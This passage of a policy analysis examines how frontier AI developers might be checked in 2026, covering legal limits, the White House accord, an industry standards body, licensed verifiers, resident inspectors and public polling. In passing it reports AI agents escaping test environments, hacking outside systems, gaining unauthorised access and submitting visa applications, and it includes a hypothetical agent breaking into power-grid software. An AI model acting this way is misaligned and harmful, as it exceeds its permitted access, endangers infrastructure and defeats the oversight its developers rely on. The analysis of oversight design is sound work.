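American courts distrust prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. Whether that distrust extends to rules about AI models depends partly on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A trial court treated the program as speech. On appeal, the judges did not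 extend that reasoning to object code, because it instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. Weights are more like object code, since nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. But the case set no binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Even if the First Amendment did apply, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a well-designed approval system. The Supreme Court described such a system in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censors. A censor could delay a film only for a short, fixed period, a court had to rule promptly, and the censor had to prove that the First Amendment didn't protect the film. FRONTIER's emergency orders follow this pattern fairly closely, with expiry dates, a quick hearing and the burden of proof on the secretary. The letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June had none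 of these features. Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend than reviewing a finished product, because courts would apply their stricter test for suppressing speech in advance.

An agency also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require a clear statute before an agency can decide matters of great economic or political importance, and requiring a licence for frontier models would almost certainly be such a matter. This is one reason to pass a new law instead of stretching export controls to cover licensing.

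Mark and Scher consider the agency's procedures the largest obstacle to an approval system. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them. FRONTIER's July version allows 180 days for its three main sets of rules. Anthropic went from announcing Mythos to selling a model of the same class in about a third of that time. Congress could shorten the delay by writing the main standards into the law, but then it would have to amend the law whenever they became outdated.

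Mark and Scher worry much less about due process, though they want the law to specify when a developer becomes entitled to build or release a model. A company whose licence the government revokes has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that is still applying. If a law leaves the point of entitlement vague, the first disputes will be about who deserves a hearing rather than whether a model is dangerous.

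### Guarding against the president

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It proposes that any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used", come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

That last condition fixes a weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Under the July version, federal officials who want to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk must use the Act's emergency procedure, but they could avoid it by giving a different reason. Lutnick's June letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and a similar letter might still be possible.

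Courts can check a false or careless finding, but they tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the Washington appeals court did when it left the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in place. Putting the burden of proof on the secretary would help, though less so if the evidence were secret and the company couldn't answer it.

A congressional override is hard to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so overriding a president's order would usually take two thirds of both houses. A more effective check would be to have orders expire after, say, 90 days unless Congress voted to extend them. FRONTIER's orders also expire, but the secretary who issued them can renew them.

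None of these safeguards covers a government request. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order for a judge to review or for Congress to cancel. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, though no federal statute requires it. Congress could require officials to publish, within a few days, any request to delay or restrict a model, even if the company agreed to it. A company that wanted to please the government would then have less reason to hide the arrangement, and voters could judge it.

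### Before anyone has enforced the law

A statute shows what an official may do, and sometimes what no official may do. The text of SB 53 is enough to establish that California's attorney general can't halt a model under the law, however alarming the developer's framework is.

A law can also change companies' behavior before anyone enforces it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's and Europe's rules, months before the Commission could fine anyone. But a company may write such a document to satisfy the law with as little effort as possible, and we can't tell from the text of the law whether the company changed its behavior.

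The text of a law also does not show whether officials will use their powers. Gujarat's regulator could close factories, but it rarely punished those slightly over the pollution limit. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but did not. An AI regulator also needs staff who can understand a frontier model, and passing a law does not supply them. Bills are even weaker evidence, because their sponsors keep changing them. FRONTIER's July version would have limited state laws, but Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

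The European investigations would be a better test if they open. The Commission would have to decide what to ask for, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have to hand over records or argue that the research exemption covers them. If they argue that, a court may eventually rule on whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release.

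## Designs for independent checks: industry bodies, licensed verifiers and resident inspectors

Outside checks on frontier AI developers need people who can test frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers. Designs for independent checks therefore tend to rely on the industry's money, staff or offices. Companies, officials and researchers proposed several such designs in 2026, which differ in who appoints and pays the examiners and in what happens when an examiner objects to a release.

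### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a developer of frontier models should set up:

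1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

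The board committee is probably the most useful layer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, staff with such a warning could take it to directors as well as executives. But OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt a release, so a committee won't necessarily hear the warnings or act on them.

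The outside auditor has limited independence and authority. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The auditor judges whether the company's controls work, not whether a model is safe enough to release. If the auditor finds a serious problem, only the company's own executives and directors can stop the release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no legal duties and at first had no dates. The White House's SI Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was supposed to follow it up. Gold (2026) reported on 13 October, in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the task force had taken its first action after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, and two days later, in *White House's AI task force gets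 to work*, that it had formally adopted a charter.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on boards is even weaker, since the White House says only that each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). A company that misses any of these dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

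Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Outsiders will struggle to judge which view is right unless they can read the auditors' findings, and none of the reported commitments requires a company to publish those findings.

### When competitors agree to be careful

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. American antitrust law, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared test of models' hacking skill is probably lawful, because each company still decides what to sell and when. An agreement to hold back new models for three months would be much riskier legally, because customers would have to wait for products the companies would otherwise compete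 to supply.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that banning competitive bids protected the public from unsafe buildings. The president's approval doesn't help much either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Court said that officials' tacit approval would not have given them immunity. Even exchanging information carries some risk. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies need a go-between, either a government or a private body, to share safety research without breaking antitrust law.

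Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to these companies writing them. Cohere competes with them, so it has an interest in the matter. But a safety standard that only the richest developers could afford to meet would exclude rivals even if nobody intended it to.

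### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to offer a model in the United States. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need to pay testers high salaries and would need a lot of computing power.

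His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. It writes rules, examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court.

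Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. That plan stalled when too few officials supported a draft executive order. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to go ahead without the government, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have opened by early December, and nobody has explained what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

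The plan copies FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, but has no equivalent of the SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA. No public official would therefore check whether the rules favoured the companies that wrote them. The plan also lacks a law that makes companies join, so a developer that disliked a ruling could resign and release its model anyway.

Leaving out the government also exposes the body to lawsuits. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange had broken antitrust law when it made its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas broker without a hearing. The Court noted that the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to set fixed commissions, because the SEC did supervise those. A developer that failed the Standards Authority's tests could bring a case like the Texas broker's.

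If an AI self-regulator had the legal power to block releases, Congress would probably need an agency that could review its decisions within days. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation may not use government power unsupervised.

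### Five problems for an AI self-regulator

A self-regulator for AI would face difficulties that FINRA mostly doesn't, even with an agency overseeing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* identifies five of them. Its three contributors include former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute.

The first concern is independence, because companies would pay their own examiners, as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies. FINRA addresses this with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest over time.

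Independent checks are harder to design for national security risks. A test that shows how a model could attack a power grid is itself dangerous if it leaks, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Close supervision by intelligence agencies might protect the body but turn it into a branch of those agencies. Without their involvement, some of the most serious capabilities might go unexamined.

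Legitimacy is a problem because foreign governments have little reason to accept an American industry body as the judge of what is safe. Americans may not trust it either if it tests for hacking but ignores their worries about jobs and privacy.

The body would also need guaranteed access to models and enough people who could test them. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Britain has a respected government tester, the AI Security Institute, but it also lacks guaranteed access. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a power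 to stop them.

The last problem is measurement. Models soon reach the maximum score on existing tests, scores are often published without uncertainty estimates, and a certificate for one version may mean little after the next update.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes splitting the work into three parts with separate structures and finances. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from the AI industry. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons. The third part would handle evaluation. This split would stop companies from buying a lenient definition of safety, which would do more damage than a single lenient test because it would affect every model. The organisation writing the definitions would still need a steady income, most obviously from Congress. One of the three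 parts, or an agency, would also need to be given the power to stop a release, because splitting the work doesn't create that power.

### Licensed private verifiers

A government could also license several private examiners and let them compete for developers' business, an arrangement called a regulatory market. In Ball's version, joining is optional. A developer that meets an examiner's standard of care gets a certificate, and people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model then can't sue the developer for damages. The government authorises and oversees the examiners, which can differ in cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

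Ball would have them oversee a whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball thinks companies are more stable to regulate than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a rule for a "frontier model" soon covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Overseeing the company would also cover more of its decisions than a review shortly before release.

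In 2025, California considered a bill along these lines, SB 813, under which the state attorney general would have licensed the private regulators. An appropriations committee blocked the bill. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a policy organisation where Ball was a fellow when he published his framework.

The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, objects that the scheme would act mostly after harm has occurred. If a developer skips certification and releases a dangerous model, nobody stops the release, and victims can only sue afterwards, perhaps bankrupting the company. Leicht doubts that this threat would deter people who believe they are about to transform history. This is a good objection to the penalty, but it understates the value of certification. A verifier can examine a company before a release and demand changes, as long as the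 company wants the certificate enough to make them.

How much a company wants to join depends on the lawsuits it expects. The company in the earlier invented example, which faced $500 million in expected damages, would accept conditions that cost up to that amount and decline anything that cost more. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in court and therefore little reason to join, however dangerous its model. Leicht also notes that the scheme works best when liability law is unpredictable and frightening, which gives its supporters a reason to oppose making that law clearer.

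Competition between verifiers could produce better tests, but it could also reward lenient verifiers. The government could assign verifiers by lottery, as Gujarat's reformers assigned auditors, though this would remove much of the competition that Ball wants. Congress could also give the verifier's opinion more weight. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier, whose warning could lead to a government order.

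### Inspectors who work inside the company

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. These embedded evaluators could see training runs, internal use and staff disagreements that an examiner given only a finished model would miss.

The incidents of 2026 show why a resident inspector could matter. A UN scientific panel found that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access, and later a fourth. An inspector at Anthropic could have asked for that search before OpenAI's disclosure. It is less certain that an inspector at OpenAI would have understood the traffic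 any sooner than its engineers did.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. *Who Can Say No?* argues that the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervisors effective. Their pay comes from the state or a compulsory levy, so a bank can't cut it off. They can escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product, block a dividend or take away a licence. An embedded evaluator with only a desk and the right to publish has neither this secure funding nor these powers.

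Bank supervisors also fail. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Inspectors may come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, or hope for a job at the company they inspect. *Who Can Say No?* recommends fixed terms and a waiting period before an inspector can join that company.

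The paper wants every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person in the company can stop a model, and which person is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders examine that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI starts producing new AI more quickly than people can review it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested. If the organisation has never used or tested a stop, it should admit that.

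The company would name an owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, it would record who had objected and how the owner replied. A reviewer would later judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, since people who expect blame for every bad outcome may refuse to take useful risks.

The company would also admit a supervisor with the authority to halt some of its work. All participating developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. The supervisor would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. A short published list would define what the supervisor could halt, such as a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated capability, or the use of agents outside a sandbox.

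A contract could create these powers before any law did. The paper suggests that the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so no company has to restrain itself alone. That condition is a sensible answer to the racing problem, but the contract would also be an agreement among competitors that could keep products off the market. The developers would need legal advice, and perhaps an antitrust exemption from Congress, before signing.

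The third measure is a pair of published times: how long a company took to build a model, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined in advance. Suppose a company builds a new model every four months and its one review team needs six months for each. After a year, the company will have built three models and the team will have reviewed one. The paper calls this backlog "review debt". The two times don't measure safety, because a quick review can be better than a slow one. A company could also make checking look faster by asking for an easier review, so the paper proposes that the supervisor record both times.

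The paper lists fifty older mechanisms to show that such arrangements can start small, and labels each with the questions and measures it illustrates. They include quarantine, trial by jury and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. It finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But the researchers chose examples they already considered relevant and ranked them by how familiar they are. Rules that were tried and abandoned would rarely become famous enough to be included, so the list can't show how often small beginnings succeed. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

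### Warning the people who have to defend themselves

None of these checks helps a hospital whose attackers use a model from a developer that never took part in them. The hospital needs advance warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the way security researchers report software flaws: they tell the people who can repair the flaws before they tell the public.

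A developer, government tester or independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would screen the reports and send the serious ones to defenders, mainly agencies responsible for that kind of threat. The defenders could then work with companies to prepare. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers a new hacking ability before release, and officials and developers use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves a free biological design tool enough that it could help make pathogens. It may then be too late to withhold anything, but the government can still follow progress and develop countermeasures.

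Congress would appoint the coordinator and presumably pay for it. Neither the coordinator nor the defenders could stop a release. The scheme also depends on people agreeing about what to report, and many experts told O'Brien and colleagues that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company may then overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything if it fears punishment for staying silent, or report nothing if it doubts its legal protection.

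The proposal built on a reporting requirement in a Biden executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The clearinghouse could do part of the coordinator's job for hacking, but biological dangers would have to be handled elsewhere.

### What anyone has tried

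Outside testers have examined frontier models for several years, but at the developers' invitation. None of the designs has been tested in a real dispute where an outsider wanted to stop a frontier model and the developer refused.

| Design | Who pays the examiner | Who appoints the examiner | Who could stop a release | Tried on frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Its own executives or board | No, auditors due by 31 December |
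| Standards Authority | Probably its members | Undecided | Nobody, unless members agree or a law says so | No |
| Licensed verifiers, Ball's version | Presumably the developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Nobody, but a refusal costs legal protection | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Not clearly settled | Mostly the company | The company | Only just begun, without stop authority |
| Supervisors in *Who Can Say No?* | A common fund | An independent body | The supervisor | No |
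| Coordinated disclosure | The government | Congress | Nobody | Partly, through informal warnings |

The evidence for these designs comes from banks, brokers, factories and nuclear plants. FINRA examines thousands of brokerage firms in an old industry with settled accounting rules, so its example may be the least applicable to AI, where a handful of companies make products that nobody fully knows how to test.

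### One release under three designs

The invented company from the earlier example has a new model that would earn $2 billion in its first year and carries a 1% chance of a disaster in which a customer uses it to attack power grids. The company expects to pay $500 million in damages. A $400 million safeguard would halve the risk. Staff start using the model on 1 March. In mid-March, an agent under test escapes and breaks into a power company's control software. The company plans to release the model on 1 June.

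A Standards Authority with a 30-day review would receive the model on 2 May, two months after internal use began. Suppose its testers discover the danger to power grids on 20 May. Under the companies' current plan, the testers could object, but the company could resign from the Authority and release the model on schedule. If a law made approval compulsory, as Hassabis eventually wanted, the testers could keep the model off the American market until the company added the safeguard. They could not have prevented the break-in in March, although they might have learned of it under a rule on incident reports.

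A licensed verifier that oversaw the whole company might learn of the break-in within days and could then refuse a certificate unless the company bought the safeguard. Leaving aside the verifier's fee, the company would expect to make $1.6 billion with the safeguard and the certificate, and $1.5 billion with neither, so it would comply. But if installing the safeguard delayed the launch by more than about 18 days, the lost sales would exceed that $100 million difference. The company would then do better to release the dangerous version without a certificate, and the verifier would have no power to stop it.

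A resident inspector could see the logs of the break-in the next morning. An inspector who only had access could write a report and perhaps publish it, but the executives would decide what to do. *Who Can Say No?* proposes giving the inspector stop authority as well, which would let them order the agents back into a sandbox in March and block the release in June. Of the three designs, only this one could halt internal use, and it depends on the inspector understanding the logs.

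The date of the discovery also matters to the power companies. If the inspector told a government coordinator in mid-March, the companies would have about eleven weeks before the release on 1 June, but they would have twelve days if the discovery came on 20 May. Landolt and colleagues estimate that defenders with Mythos need about nineteen weeks to find a flaw, ship a repair and get it installed everywhere, so even a warning in March would leave many power stations without the repair at release.

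## What the public, experts and AI company staff say they want

Most designs for outside checks would work better if backed by law, and lawmakers are more likely to pass a law that voters want. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults from late September 2026. In it, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it.

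A very large majority supported the proposal, but it was rather vague. A federal agency, a licensed verifier and the companies' planned Standards Authority could all claim their standards were independent. The question also didn't specify what should happen to a model that fails.

Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. The higher support for a pause seems odd, because a compulsory pause is about the strictest regulation possible. One explanation is that the pause question also covered data centres, and some of the 63% may have cared more about those than about AI development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most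 Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that many people blame data centres for rising electricity prices.

### Support for a power to stop a model

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026. In its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one.

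*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran on 10 and 11 June. In the survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents preferred safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%. The institute drew its sample from people who had signed up to take surveys, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

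British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents, including extra people from groups that surveys often miss, such as those with low incomes or few digital skills. It was carried out in November 2024 (NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). Of those surveyed, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Over 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety (National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI*). In a December 2025 poll reported by Global Government Forum, 85% supported a power to remove harmful tools from public access.

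These British questions concern products already in use, and the 2024 survey focused on applications such as policing and health care. The answers are therefore better evidence of public support for a power like the European Commission's to take a model off the market than for a power to refuse its release or halt its internal use.

### Whom people trust to decide

Few people want companies to decide alone. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 people in November and December 2025 and found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic Survey Reveals Public's AI Hopes and Fears*). In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

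Americans trust the government on AI no more than they trust the companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% doubted that companies would develop it responsibly, The Next Web reported. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 23% said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans would, and 39% trusted neither party (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

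Some of this distrust depends on who is in office. Democrats have recently become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI (Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). But in Fox News polls the overall level of distrust has hardly changed since 2023, when a Democrat was president, and was 63% in early 2026 (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Under a new president, the share of voters who distrust the government to regulate AI might therefore stay about the same, even if different voters make up that share.

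A person can expect the government to do a mediocre job and still prefer it to a company that profits from the release. This may explain why 80% want federal officials to have a power that 67% doubt they would use well. People may also want someone other than the government to do the technical work. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. When asked who should make the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies acting together and only 16% chose each company for itself. Respondents could evidently pick more than one answer.

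Gallup's 53% is the most favorable result in these polls for an industry body such as the Standards Authority. Verasight's results are less favorable, because 43% thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies and only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

Taken together, the answers favour independent testers backed by a public authority, although the pollsters asked about each part separately. The FRONTIER Act divides the work in roughly this way between a licensed verifier and the commerce secretary.

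Americans disagree more about the states. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that voters trust the states over the federal government by three to one. Both could be true, since someone may trust their state more but still favor a single national rule. However, only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI.

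Another disadvantage of an American regulator is that people in other countries trust the United States less than the European Union to regulate AI effectively. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to do so, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

### Similar questions with different answers

The size of a majority depends a good deal on the question. The Center Square reported that 45% of registered voters in a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people thought there was too little government regulation of AI, whereas Annenberg's figure a few months earlier was 65%. Results also differ on how worried people are, as a comparison with ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) shows, and on whether to halt development, the subject of Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has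 broad support* (2025).

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Independent review: 89% support (Verasight, June 2026) | Formal review process created by the government: 68% support (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) |
| Amount of regulation | Too little: 65% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | Too little: 45% (The Center Square, June 2026) |
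| Halting development | Temporary pause until regulations are stronger: 67% in favour (Verasight, July–August 2025) | Choice of four speeds: 30% stop, 47% slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
| Human extinction | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival: 73% (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | High risk of extinction: 33% (ABC News, October 2026) |

The word "government" probably explains part of the gap on pre-deployment review, though one pollster sampled all adults and the other only likely voters. The gap on halting development is easier to explain, because the polls offered different choices. Verasight offered only a pause or nothing, so the Journal's 63% for a pause includes many people who would have settled for a slowdown. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and more people chose that than a complete stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported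 the same preference for slowing AI without stopping it.

The two extinction figures are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has good reason to be concerned but probably wouldn't call the risk high.

Pollsters can also influence people by the order of their questions. In a 2025 survey for the campaign group Demand Progress, they first asked whether AI could be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users", and then whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release (Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025)). People who have just been thinking about nuclear weapons are more likely to say yes. Wording can have a similar effect. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which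 voters of both parties agreed that the public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires, but few people would say that billionaires should overrule the public.

These problems change the percentages much more than they change which view is more common. Even in The Center Square's poll, voters who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who wanted less by more than three to one.

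### What people would give up

Polls on AI safety are more informative when the question mentions a downside. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful AI development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed supported stricter regulation even if it meant losing America's lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Although 69% of Americans told Quinnipiac that staying ahead of China mattered, Americans seem to care more about safety. About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence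 is developing too fast*).

But losing a race with China is a distant harm, and slower development may not seem like a harm to the 64% who already think AI is moving too fast. None of these questions involved giving up something people use. A better test would be to ask whether they would still want a 90-day review if it delayed a new medicine or took away a tool they relied on at work, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June.

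People may also hold their opinions on AI weakly. In the poll Gold describes, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last in importance among 13 issues, though it became more prominent before the midterm elections. A legislator could oppose something that 86% of voters support and lose very few votes if most of those voters care more about other issues.

The surveys are also limited by what respondents know. In Annenberg's survey, 22% had heard little or nothing about AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*). Many of the rest will know about chatbots but not what a verifier does or how a model might behave differently during a test. Their answers are good evidence that they would accept an outside check, but poor evidence about which one would work. People would probably have supported Gujarat's old audit system too, despite its many false readings.

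### What experts have endorsed

Experts know more about the options, but older surveys of them have a similar weakness. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading developers should do, and 51 replied. About 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. But on average the experts agreed with all 50 listed practices, and they didn't have to choose between a quick review and a thorough one, or decide who has the final say when an auditor and a chief executive disagree. The survey also predates the frontier-model laws and the incidents of 2026, so it is mainly useful as a record of how early this consensus formed.

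### The employees' letter

AI company staff understand the models and stand to lose money if development slows, so their support for restraint should count for more than an outsider's. On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and the total soon reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

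Staff at several AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request makes sense when companies are racing, because a government could slow them all at once. But people could sign it while disagreeing about who should order a slowdown and when.

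Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, so it was not a staff revolt. OpenAI said in a statement that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). An employee at either company therefore took little risk by signing. The letter is good evidence that some senior people wanted the option of a slowdown, but weaker evidence that staff would resist their executives to get one.

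The number of signatures also doesn't measure what most staff think. The signatories selected themselves, and colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about a manager's reaction or never seen the letter. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, when alarm was unusually high. An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees would be far more informative, especially if it asked whether they had seen executives overrule a safety recommendation.

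Employees had directly opposed their companies' interests in another letter earlier in the year. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*), but OpenAI still made its deal with the Pentagon.

### When companies consult the public

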